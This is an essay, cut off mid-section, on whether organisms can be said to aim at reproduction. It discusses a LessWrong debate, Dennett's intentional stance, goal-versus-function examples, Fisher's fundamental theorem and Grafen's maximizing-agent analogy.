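# Is reproduction the goal of organisms? Goal attribution and the intentional stance in biology and AI

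## The claim that organisms aim to reproduce

Goal attribution in biology means explaining what an organism does by naming an outcome it is supposedly trying to bring about. For example, swallows fly south to escape the cold, and stags fight to win mates. Biologists often treat these goals as serving one overall goal, reproduction. They attribute this goal to bacteria and oak trees as readily as to birds, even though an oak tree has no concept of reproduction. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether such attributions state facts about organisms, are useful fictions, or come from a human habit of seeing purpose where there is none.

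Tim Tyler made a blunt version of the claim in a 2009 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In *Cynical about Cynicism* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained in passing about people who credit humans with a subconscious motive to spread their genes. Tyler, a reader, saw nothing cynical in the idea and called it a central organising principle of biology. Another reader, whom Tyler addressed as Anon, objected that human brains mostly contain no such motive. People act on emotions such as fear, anger, love and curiosity. These probably helped their ancestors to reproduce, but the link is indirect, which is why people still enjoy sex when they use contraception and men do not fall in love with sperm banks.

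Tyler maintained that biologists are "basically correct in identifying the primary goal of organisms as self-reproduction". Some organisms malfunction, and some live in environments their ancestors never met, but Tyler wrote that if organisms have any goal, it is this one. In Tyler's view, organisms act "as though" reproduction were their main motive, much as the chess computer Deep Blue acts as though it wants to win. Tyler treated whether the brain explicitly represents this motive as a side issue for philosophers.

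The other readers looked for counterexamples, such as people who take vows of celibacy and couples who adopt a child from abroad when they could have their own. One reader reported caring more about staying alive than about having children, and added that a drive to reproduce would predict very little of that reader's behaviour, while self-preservation and a taste for novelty would predict much of it.

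Tyler's defenders replied that many celibates fail to stay celibate or took the vow after having children, and that the rest are so rare that one might class them as defective from the standpoint of spreading genes. Rarity is a fair point, because the claim concerns what organisms tend to do. Calling the rest defective is more problematic, because if every organism that doesn't reproduce is defective, no behaviour could be evidence against the claim. Adoption is harder to dismiss, since adoptive parents do everything other parents do, with great effort, for a child who carries none of their genes.

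The defenders did better on self-preservation. One of them argued that survival is mostly a means to reproduction, so an organism should value its own survival less as it ages and has more children. Parents do step between an attacker and their children. An organism that cared only about survival would have no reason to do this or to value its life less with age, so of the two goals, only reproduction predicts these behaviors.

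The thread ended in a compromise. One participant wrote that organisms obviously do not optimise their genetic fitness directly, but that anyone who wants to predict them with little effort can name something they seem to optimise and use that as a rough model. Such a model can be useful despite exceptions, though it will probably give little insight and more bias than slower methods would. The reader who had raised celibacy agreed completely. The participant who proposed the compromise suspected that Tyler meant something stronger, and expected to disagree if so.

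### Truth, prediction and the best available model

Tyler's sentence combines three claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The first is that reproduction is the organism's goal because of something about the organism itself. The second is that assuming this goal lets a biologist predict what organisms do. The third is that a biologist can predict better with this assumption than with any other method that takes the same effort.

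A model can predict well even if one of its assumptions is false. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the evolutionary biologist Gardner (2019) gives the example of biologists who study the rise and fall of rabbit populations. They let the number of rabbits take fractional values, though nobody thinks fractional rabbits exist. Gardner argues that all models are false in some respect, so the right test for treating an organism as an agent with a goal is whether this helps scientists form and check hypotheses. The paper reviews *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, and complains that the book spends its effort on whether organisms fit the description of an agent.

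That is a good defence of the predictive claim, but it does not support the claim about truth. The rabbit case is also unusually easy, because the error from a fractional rabbit is known to be less than one rabbit. Nobody has a similar bound on the error from assuming that a celibate monk or an adoptive parent is trying to reproduce.

Some biologists and philosophers take the literal view that every organism, with or without a nervous system, has a real capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity, and that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain this capacity. *Biological agency* calls this position theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Tyler does not need to make such a strong claim.

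The best model depends on what one wants to predict. The reader who preferred self-preservation was thinking of one person's ordinary days, which a list of that person's likes and fears will predict better than any theory of reproduction. Such a list is no help in predicting the age at which a species of fish should start to breed. So both sides of the thread could be right about the cases they had in mind. Tyler's "side issue" is a side issue only for someone asking about prediction, because what an organism is really after is almost entirely a question about the contents of its brain.

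### Selection, fitness and function

Reproduction deserves more attention than any other goal an observer might attribute to organisms, because of the process that produced them. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring inherit the differences. Suppose that one in a hundred beetles in a population is brown and the rest are green, that offspring always match their parent, and that a brown beetle leaves on average 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that a green beetle leaves. Each generation multiplies the ratio of brown to green by 1.1. After 50 generations a little over half the beetles are brown, and after 100 more than 99% are. This happens without any beetle wanting it, and nothing in the calculation refers to what beetles want.

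Fitness is a measure of the expected reproductive success of an individual or a type. A brown beetle may be eaten by a bird on its first day of life, but brown beetles still have higher fitness than beetles of another color if they reproduce more on average. Biologists define fitness in several ways, and the choice of definition affects what organisms supposedly aim at.

When this process repeats over many traits and many thousands of generations, the survivors have many features that helped their ancestors to breed. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, states Darwin's conclusion that organisms will appear "as if" designed to maximise their survival and reproductive success. This conclusion is about what the apparent design is for and doesn't require the design to be perfect. Gardner borrows an example from William Paley, the theologian who argued that the intricacy of living things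 pointed to a divine maker. Even when a watch is broken, its workings show that it is for telling the time. Tyler's remark that "some organisms break" relies on the same idea, as a sterile animal still has the organs and instincts of a breeding one.

A trait's function, in the sense most useful here, is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but selection favoured hearts for the pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) describes this "selected effects" family of definitions and its competitors. The philosopher Robert Cummins, for instance, ignored history and defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, such as the body's capacity to deliver oxygen. Historical definitions are complicated by the fact that functions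 change. Feathers may have spread first as mating displays, then kept their owners warm, and later still made good flight surfaces. The essay *Rethinking Biological Functions* instead defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals. On that view, a biologist has to know the organism's goals before assigning functions to its parts, and so cannot use the history of selection to identify the functions and then infer the goals from them.

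### When function and goal come apart

A goal is an outcome that a whole system's behaviour tends towards, or that an observer describes it as tending towards. In a represented goal, an inner state of the system stands for the outcome and helps cause the behaviour. An observer attributes an as-if goal because the system behaves as though it had that goal, without claiming anything about the system's inner states. Tyler was attributing an as-if goal, at least in the more careful sentences.

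Some things have functions but not goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Only behaviours, processes and whole animals can have goals. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two often look identical. If a bird dances to attract mates, it seems to make no difference whether a biologist calls mating the function of the dance or its goal.

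The philosopher Larry Wright gave a counterexample in 1973, in which the goal of a behavior differs from its function. Certain freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of the day. Wright said that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish by shining lamps on the plankton and watching how they respond. He said that its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen varies with sunlight.

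Okasha accepts the point of the example but corrects its biology. Light is the main cue that the plankton follow, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the movement keeps them away from predators. Okasha adds that if a behaviour achieves its goal and the goal then causes a further benefit, the goal also contributes to fitness. A biologist could just as well call the goal the function, because picking out "the" function from a chain of causes is partly a matter of convention. The goal and the function are clearly distinct only when the goal and the benefit merely occur together in nature, as a level of light and safety from predators do, so that a lamp can provide the light without the safety.

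The example makes it harder to claim that reproduction is the "primary goal" of organisms. If we infer the plankton's goal from experiments with lamps, that goal is a level of light. Following the light was useful because it kept plankton safe, and staying safe was useful because it let them breed. To say that their goal is to reproduce, one has to trace this explanation back to its last step and treat that step as the animal's own goal.

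Biologists distinguish between proximate and ultimate explanations. A proximate explanation describes how an individual's body and brain produce a behaviour, and an ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured it. ("Ultimate" does not mean deeper or more correct.) For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. The ultimate explanation, phrased in terms of goals, is that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. According to Okasha, the proximate explanation is that the bee is responding to hormonal impulses, and its nervous system is too simple for it to want any such thing. Both explanations can be correct because they answer different questions.

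Much of the LessWrong quarrel fits this pattern. Anon offered a proximate account of people, in terms of emotions, and Tyler offered an ultimate one but did not keep to it. Besides using the phrase "as though", Tyler wrote that organisms act in a way that is "intended" to promote their fitness and merely hold some wrong assumptions about their environment. Intentions and assumptions belong to a proximate account, so Anon was entitled to ask where in the brain they were.

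### Three settings for talk of goals

Okasha sorts goal attributions by the debate in which they arise, and each debate has its own standard for what counts as a goal.

In the mid-twentieth century, the debate about goals covered directed processes of every kind. The biologist Ernst Mayr's examples included a bacterium moving towards oxygen, a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, and the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. For Mayr, an evolved program guides such a process to an endpoint, where it stops. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined goal-directed systems by their behaviour instead. Such a system can reach its endpoint by several routes and gets back on course after a disturbance, as the body does when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. But a marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it is dropped, so Nagel had to add a further, rather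 obscure condition to exclude marbles. Okasha doubts that these processes form a unified class. A biologist can't learn how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a salamander regrows a leg, and the cases may share only the impression of purpose they give human observers. Okasha thinks the best hope for a real common feature is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about.

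Researchers in animal cognition ask a stricter question, whether an animal has a goal in mind. When a predator approaches its young, the piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing and leads the intruder away, adjusting the act to the intruder's position and movement. The researcher Carolyn Ristau concluded that the bird wants to draw the intruder off. *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders, makes long detours to reach prey it can no longer see. The detours look just as intelligent, but experiments found no planning behind them, only a simple rule for steering by horizontal lines in the spider's field of view. Okasha thinks that some animals probably do have goals in this sense, and that observers have been too quick to attribute them to others. Even observers who interpret the plover's behavior generously attribute to it a desire about the intruder, not about its number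 of descendants.

In evolutionary explanations, biologists treat an organism as if it were a rational agent whose traits are means to an overall goal, reproduction. They might say, for example, that a female rat kills her malformed pups because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. Okasha defends this practice as a valuable heuristic, provided that the organism's traits evolved to serve one overall end, and quotes several biologists who follow it. Derek Roff wrote in a 1992 book on life histories that "the primary goal of any organism is to reproduce". Grafen (2007), in *The formal Darwinism project*, called the organism's body and behaviour an "instrument" that it wields "in pursuit of a maximand", the quantity it is trying to make as large as possible. West and Gardner (2013), in *Adaptation and inclusive fitness*, described the "objective" of social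 behaviour as maximising inclusive fitness, a measure that also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction.

Some of these statements are more cautious than others. West and Gardner describe only an as-if goal, what organisms "should appear designed to maximise". Roff put quotation marks around the organism's first "decision", when to start breeding, but not around its goal. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Life history traits are shaped by trade-offs* states that individuals "exist to produce as many successful progeny as possible", qualified only by the phrase "from an evolutionary point of view". The University of Jyväskylä stated in the headline of a 2019 press release that organisms "aim to maximise inclusive fitness". Tyler's version was no looser than these. Biologists who write this way mostly know what they are leaving out, but a reader without that background can easily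 take such a sentence as a report on what animals want.

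## How treating something as an agent yields predictions

A biologist who credits a bird with the goal of reproducing still has to work out what the bird will do next. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described a way to do this, the "intentional stance", and compared it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do.

From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its material and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on a hot burner. From the design stance, the observer ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it is for. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This assumption holds only for a working clock, so predicting what the clock will do when it is full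 of liquid helium requires the physical stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, applies the design stance to hearts, kidneys and the stamens of flowers as well as to machines.

An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. (Philosophers call a mental state "intentional" when it is about something, as a belief can be about the weather. The word does not mean "deliberate" here.) This often takes less work than the design stance, but the observer has to assume not only that the thing is in working order but also that its design is close to the best one for its purposes.

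### A mouse and a chess program

In the 1981 version of the procedure, the observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. The observer then works out which beliefs the object ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and which desires it ought to have. Finally, the observer predicts that the object will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

The predictions depend on how the observer decides what the agent "ought" to believe and want. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths that are relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. Someone at a party learns who is there, but not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers. Attributing a false belief requires a specific explanation, such as that a usually honest friend lied. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones, which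 for people are survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and adds desires for whatever the agent believes will help satisfy them. The claim that organisms aim to reproduce is stronger than including procreation in this list, because it treats the other five as means to reproduction.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese at another on the right. An observer can work out the mouse's beliefs from where the cat and the cheese are and the fact that the mouse can see them, and its desires from the fact that mice eat cheese and cats eat mice. Treating the mouse as rational only means assuming that it puts these together: there is a cat on the left, it is bad to go where a cat is, so go right. The observer does not need to know anything about the mouse's brain, its history in mazes, or mouse reproduction. The observer could derive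 both desires from reproduction, since a mouse that starves or gets eaten has no more young, but that would not change the prediction here.

A chess program's main desire is easy to identify, because the rules make checkmate the goal. The observer has to guess at its lesser desires, such as how much it values capturing a bishop against keeping its king safe. Its beliefs include the position of every piece and perhaps some facts about its opponent, such as that the opponent can't see four moves ahead. The last step, finding the best move, is hard, and an observer who plays worse than the program often can't do it. The observer can still rule out most moves because, as Dennett points out, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. A person playing against a modern program can be almost certain that it will win and still have little idea of its next move.

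### Prediction without the mechanism

An observer can predict that a mouse will flee a cat without knowing which of many possible mechanisms makes it flee, provided that something has ensured the mouse has one. Natural selection provides such mechanisms in mice, as programmers do in a chess program. Dennett imagines explorers on a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply and decay. If the explorers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work there, they can work out what threatens and sustains these creatures, attribute beliefs and desires accordingly, and start predicting what they will do. Dennett considers this an innocent kind of anthropomorphism because the explorers carry over only the ideas of perception, action and rationality, and no human tastes. Rationality is a strong assumption, though. Dennett is confident that evolution "must" deliver it in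 the long run, but biologists have to check that case by case.

Attributing a goal also lets us predict behavior in situations that a list of movements doesn't cover. Suppose an experimenter trains a mouse to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a series of movements, it would take four steps and poke the air. Anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food expects a fifth step. Dennett offers this as a thought experiment, but most people who have kept mice would probably expect the fifth step.

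The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that the intentional stance is justified when varied behaviours serve one goal. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. A physiologist is unlikely to find anything that all these behaviours share and other behaviours lack, but the goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because it has one response to one kind of input, which a wiring diagram describes just as well.

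Without some such standard, everything would be an agent. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This belief and desire correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because we already knew it would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

People who know nothing about wiring can usefully predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. But the same device, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it makes this a belief about heat. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, fewer interpretations fit, until only one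 is practical. On this view, thermostats and people differ only in degree, though enormously. Critics have responded by imagining systems that behave like agents but seem to have the wrong internal workings, such as a machine that looks up every response in a giant table or a body that someone steers by remote control.

### Reasoning from later events to earlier ones

Saying that a mouse goes right in order to get the cheese explains its movement by something that has not happened yet. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, argue that assumptions about later events can legitimately support predictions of earlier ones. They imagine a scientist with no notion of minds or purposes who studies a blob on the floor below a rugged slope. In each trial, a ball rolls down the slope and drops out of one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, within five seconds. In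 more than 90% of trials, the blob ends up directly under the chute the ball drops from, also within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. A line on the floor runs midway between the chutes, and the scientist has to predict which side of it the blob will be on after three seconds.

Suppose the blob's top speed is 2 cm a second. If it is going to be under the left chute at five seconds, then at three seconds it has two seconds left and can be at most 4 cm away. The line is 5 cm from the chute, so the blob must already be on the left. The later event is evidence about the earlier one, though it doesn't cause it, just as a train's expected arrival at noon is evidence about where it will be at eleven. A scientist who knew the blob's internal workings could get the same answer by calculating forwards. But the slope is so uneven that the release settings that send the ball left form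 a list with no visible order, whereas the outcome can be described in one sentence by saying that the blob ends up where the ball comes out.

The reasoning still works when the ball and the blob are somewhat unreliable. In McGregor and Chrisley's worked example, half the releases use settings that send the ball left 99% of the time, the other half use settings that send it right 99% of the time, and the blob matches the ball in 90% of trials. Out of 100 trials, 50 are left releases, the ball takes the wrong chute in one, and the blob doesn't match the ball in ten. Even if all 11 of these were left releases, the blob would still have gone left in 39 of the 50. The scientist can therefore predict that the blob will go left after a left release with a probability of at least 78%, without knowing how the blob works.

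So far the blob has something like a goal but nothing like a belief. McGregor and Chrisley add the belief by enclosing the slope in a lead-lined box, shutting it, and then using a magnet to divert the ball to the other chute. A scientist who reasons only from the usual outcome expects the blob to follow the ball. But if no influence from the magnet can reach the blob, the blob should go to the wrong chute, as it would have done with the magnet off. The imaginary world in which the magnet is off then serves as a false belief.

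Psychologists test children on the same distinction with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, Anne moves it to another box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Young children tend to point to where the marble is now. Someone who attributed goals to Sally but no beliefs would give the same answer, but psychologists disagree about why young children give it.

McGregor and Chrisley defend a way of reasoning and leave open whether the blob really has a goal. Their argument also depends on an outcome that nearly always happens, and reproduction is seldom like that. An oak drops many thousands of acorns in its life and very few become trees, so nobody can infer what an acorn will do next week from its future offspring. Biologists who treat reproduction as a goal have to use it to rank the options, as a chess player uses checkmate, and this again requires assuming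 good design.

### The Martian and real patterns

If the intentional stance is only a shortcut for observers who cannot do the physics, a cleverer observer might find no beliefs or goals anywhere. Dennett credits this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians who understood people as well as engineers understand thermostats and could predict every human movement from the behaviour of particles.

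Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move to order 500 shares of General Motors without noticing that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human who both observe Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The person she is speaking to is about to bring the boss home for dinner, and she asks them to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn and touch of the brakes, and cannot understand how the human managed with so little information.

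Dennett's contest and his stockbroker example both show that an observer can know all the physics and still miss a pattern, but they don't show that the pattern is one of beliefs and goals. McGregor and Chrisley point out that a Martian who could only calculate forwards would be just as baffled by a human who infers that a rock must cross a line halfway down a slope because it will roll to the bottom. Nobody concludes from this that the rock wants to reach the bottom. The stockbroker example has the same weakness, since a rock can also reach the bottom by countless paths. Showing that beliefs and goals are involved takes further evidence, such as the blob going to the wrong chute when the magnet's effects cannot reach it.

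In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, in rows that alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, but some of the dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions is usually shorter. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900, so nine wrong dots add about 90 bits to the rule. With 90 wrong dots, listing the exceptions this way saves nothing, though a more efficient code can still describe the picture in roughly 420 bits. If a random half of the dots are wrong, no code is shorter than the full list on average, so no pattern remains. Tyler Millhouse's checkerboard images, which Geometry Matters reproduces, show the same effect in computer files. Each of the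 six images takes up 65 KB uncompressed, and as the noise increases, they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

An observer can often accept some errors, so more than one way of predicting can be sensible. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong, and Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says Jones's pattern is only an appearance. Jones replies that an illusion would not make money, and that a quick rule leaves time for more bets. Dennett thinks there may be nothing that settles which of them is right.

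Dennett also imagines a chess player inside the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells, which switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, one can build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who can see every cell could predict everything the computer does perfectly from that one rule, but would have to update trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Someone who realises that the cells are playing chess can instead predict White's next move by looking for the best one. This prediction fails if the program plays badly or if stray debris breaks the machine.

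By this test, "organisms do what leaves them the most offspring" could describe a real pattern despite many exceptions, because it is very short and covers a great many species. But any reduction in the length of the description is enough to pass, so "organisms try to stay alive" may describe a real pattern too. Passing the test does not show which is the better guide.

### Where the predictions fail

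An observer using the intentional stance cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but may be confident that a particular trader will not buy utilities today. The stance also gives no clear answer about people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. When an agent reasons badly in one area after another, the observer must replace the assumption of rationality with a growing list of the agent's actual habits. Dennett notes that this returns the observer to the design stance.

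Treating an organism as an agent can also give wrong predictions when the organism is damaged or something interferes with it. Okasha describes ants that carry a liver fluke, a parasitic worm that must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. An observer could predict this by assuming that the fluke wants to reach a sheep, but not by assuming that the ant wants to survive and breed.

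A wrong guess about what a healthy animal wants is harder to notice. If the mouse walks towards the cat, the observer can say that it did not see the cat, or that it wanted something in that direction more than it feared the cat. Dennett observes that people try explanations like these first and question the agent's rationality only as a last resort. With enough such explanations, any behaviour can be made to fit the attributed desire. Mathematical versions of the intentional stance make this problem precise.

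The psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected for this reason that talk of beliefs and desires was empty. Dennett answers with a prediction that could fail: if a thousand American mathematicians are asked what seven times five is, more than 900 will say 35. But he grants that a correct prediction would not show how mathematicians multiply, because the observer has assumed their rationality without explaining it.

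### Projected goals

Okasha also worries, more broadly, that people read goals into nature. Many psychological studies suggest that humans have an inbuilt bias, from a young age, to see intention and purpose where there is none and to prefer explanations based on purpose to those based on mechanism. Okasha adds that this bias may have evolved because it helped people survive, and that it may affect scientists and philosophers too. People easily talk this way, as when an electrician explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths.

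The studies suggest that people attribute purposes too freely, but they do not show which attributions are wrong, and a bias in observers cannot make their predictions come true. Dennett uses this last point against the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that the pattern existed only in the minds of observers. Dennett replies that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them. McGregor and Chrisley's scientist strengthens this reply, because that scientist lacks the human tendency to see minds and still finds something like goals and beliefs useful.

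How much the reply shows depends on how the predictions compare with the alternatives. The predictions about the lectern all came true, but they gave no evidence that it was an agent. The electrician's advice was also sound, since a better path to ground does protect a water pump, but it gives no reason to think that lightning wants anything. An observer can be right about a pattern and wrong about what produces it. Someone who thinks *Portia* spiders plan their detours will correctly predict that they reach their prey, but will wrongly expect them to cope when the horizontal lines they steer by are misleading. So when biologists find that such predictions succeed, this supports only the as-if version of Tyler's claim.

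### Between realism and useful fiction

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance, and that there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are genuine. He would therefore not accept that an inner representation is what makes a goal real. How well the stance predicts is an objective matter, so choosing to see a lectern as an agent does not make it one. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written for LessWrong readers, summarises this as the view that no "observer-independent" fact settles whether a system is an agent, though how well the stance works for a given observer is a fact. That goes further than Dennett did in 1981, when it seemed "intolerable" to him that something might be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

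Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find an object's centre of gravity by cutting it open, but engineers who calculate with it get the right answers. Critics of the comparison disagreed about whether centres of gravity are real or only useful fictions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, like sentences in an internal language. Paul Churchland, also a philosopher, expected neuroscience to replace the concept of belief altogether.

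Dennett's "mild realism" lies between these positions. On this view, two interpretations of one person can predict equally well overall but disagree about an important decision, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. Dennett thought some loose version of Fodor's internal language would probably prove correct, but that the stance's success did not depend on it.

McGregor and Chrisley object that Dennett's account is circular, because he defines the intentional stance in terms of beliefs and desires and then explains belief in terms of the stance. They avoid this circularity by describing the blob only in terms of its positions and speeds.

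Which of these views is right affects whether reproduction counts as a goal. A realist like Fodor would look for something inside the animal that represents reproduction. Dennett would require only that the most predictive interpretation of the animal's behaviour include reproduction as a goal, but that is still a demanding condition. The best interpretation of the mouse at the two holes involves a cat and some cheese. Reproduction should be included only if it helps to predict behaviour that hunger and fear do not.

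## How natural selection makes organisms look as if they pursue a goal

Anyone who predicts an organism's behavior by treating it as an agent assumes that its design is close to optimal for its purposes. If the purpose is reproduction, natural selection could make this assumption true. Selection has no foresight and doesn't compare options, but in simple conditions it still leaves a population with the trait that a well-informed agent would have chosen. Biologists have argued for most of a century about what happens in more complex conditions.

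### From inheritance to apparent choice

Some plants set seed without mating, so every seedling is a copy of its parent. In a field of such plants, half might flower early and leave three surviving offspring each, while the other half flower late and leave five. The average plant would leave four, and five-eighths of the next generation would flower late. Like the brown beetles, the late-flowering plants would eventually take over the population.

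Suppose a plant knew these figures, could choose when to flower, and wanted as many offspring as possible. It would flower late. Natural selection produces the same result, although no plant compares the options in advance. Early-flowering and late-flowering plants both grow in the field, and the late-flowering ones crowd out the others. This match is the basis for the claim that organisms behave as though they aimed to reproduce.

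One trait hardly looks like the work of an agent, but the process repeats. If deeper roots and hooked seeds also lead to more offspring, these traits spread through the population in turn, until every plant has all three. The traits then look as if someone had combined them for a single aim, though the mutations arose in different ancestors thousands of generations apart.

Natural selection makes an organism look as if it pursues a goal only when two conditions hold, and neither always does. First, selection must take the population to the trait that an agent with that goal would choose, or near it. Second, the organism's traits must have spread because they served the same end, since an organism whose parts worked against each other would not look like one agent.

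### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In the field of plants, average fitness rises from 4 to 4.25 in one generation. Every plant is one offspring above or below the average, so the variance in fitness is 1, and dividing it by the average of 4 gives the rise of 0.25. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published a similar but general result for organisms that reproduce sexually, and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a population's average fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to prove that selection never makes a population less fit.

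Many readers took Fisher's theorem to mean that natural selection increases a population's mean fitness. The geneticist Sewall Wright had pictured evolution as a landscape in which height represents mean fitness and selection pushes each population up the nearest hill. He thought the theorem supported this picture, but Fisher vigorously disagreed. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Birch explains what the theorem covers and what it leaves out.

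Each individual carries two copies of a gene, which may be different variants, or alleles. Fisher gave every allele an "average effect", roughly the change in fitness that would follow from adding one copy of it to a random individual. Formally, we write the fitness of an individual with alleles *i* and *j* as β*i* + β*j* plus an error, and choose the β values that make the average squared error as small as possible. If *p* is the frequency of an allele, mean fitness is twice the sum of *p*β over all the alleles. In the next generation the frequencies become *p*′ and the average effects become β′, which gives two different measures of change:

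- the total change in mean fitness is 2 Σ(*p*′β′ − *p*β)
- Fisher's partial change is 2 Σ(*p*′ − *p*)β

The theorem concerns only the partial change, which is the amount by which mean fitness would have risen if the alleles had changed in frequency but kept their old effects. In the theorem's generation-by-generation form, this change equals the additive genetic variance (the variance that the average effects account for) divided by mean fitness.

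Trees that compete for light show how much this matters. Suppose that trees also copy their parents, and that a tall tree always leaves two more offspring than a short one, but every tree leaves fewer as tall trees spread and shade the forest. When a fraction *g* of the trees are tall, a short tree leaves 10 − 6*g* offspring and a tall one leaves 12 − 6*g*. If half the trees are tall, short trees leave 7, tall trees leave 9, and the mean is 8. In the next generation, about 56% are tall. If short and tall trees still left 7 and 9 offspring, the mean would rise by 0.125 to 8.125, as the theorem requires. But the extra shade reduces every tree's offspring, so the mean falls to 7.75. Selection keeps favouring height until all the trees are tall and leave 6 offspring each, whereas trees in a forest of only short trees would leave 10 each.

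The theorem holds at every step of this decline. Birch concludes that because selection alters the average effects as well as the frequencies, Fisher's quantity is not even the part of the change that selection causes. Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, if an allele's environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch answers that where genes interact, any selection changes this environment, so the description never applies in those cases.

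Gardner accepts that the theorem does not predict perfection, but thinks it is important because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and its own fitness (or inclusive fitness, where relatives interact) as the agent's goal. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading an "agenda" into Fisher, and Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees. The forest example gives some support to Okasha's reply. The theorem correctly identifies differences in fitness between individual trees as the cause of the change, but to claim that the trees behave as if they were maximising their fitness, one still has to show that selection takes them to the best available height.

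### Grafen's maximizing agent

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to supply this missing connection. Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and breed, often predict that an animal will do what a rational agent in its position would choose from the feasible options. Grafen named this the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy, and has tried to justify it with mathematical proofs in a project called Formal Darwinism.

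One half of the mathematics describes changes in gene frequency using the Price equation, named after George Price. In its simplest form, the change in the average of any heritable score equals the covariance between the score and fitness, divided by mean fitness. If each late-flowering plant in the field scores 1 and each early one scores 0, the covariance is 0.5. Mean fitness is 4, so the share of late plants rises by 0.5/4, or 0.125, from four-eighths to five-eighths.

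The other half comes from economics. It describes an optimisation problem by listing the possible traits and naming the quantity to maximise. An individual solves the problem if no other trait on the list would give it more of that quantity.

Grafen connects the two halves with a pair of definitions. A population has "scope for selection" if the average of some possible heritable score would change, which is the case whenever individuals differ in fitness. It has "potential for positive selection" if some trait on the list does better than average, or would do so if it were present. In 2002 Grafen proved four links:

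- If every individual has the best trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with success.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best trait.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that a parent's two alleles have equal chances of reaching an offspring, and that all individuals face the same problem. At first they also excluded social behaviour and cases such as the forest, where a tree's success depends on the height of its neighbours. Grafen later extended the proofs to social behaviour by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise.

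Grafen summarizes the results as "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization". This would follow if populations settled into the states that the links describe, but in a well-known case from human genetics they don't.

### When the best genotype cannot breed true

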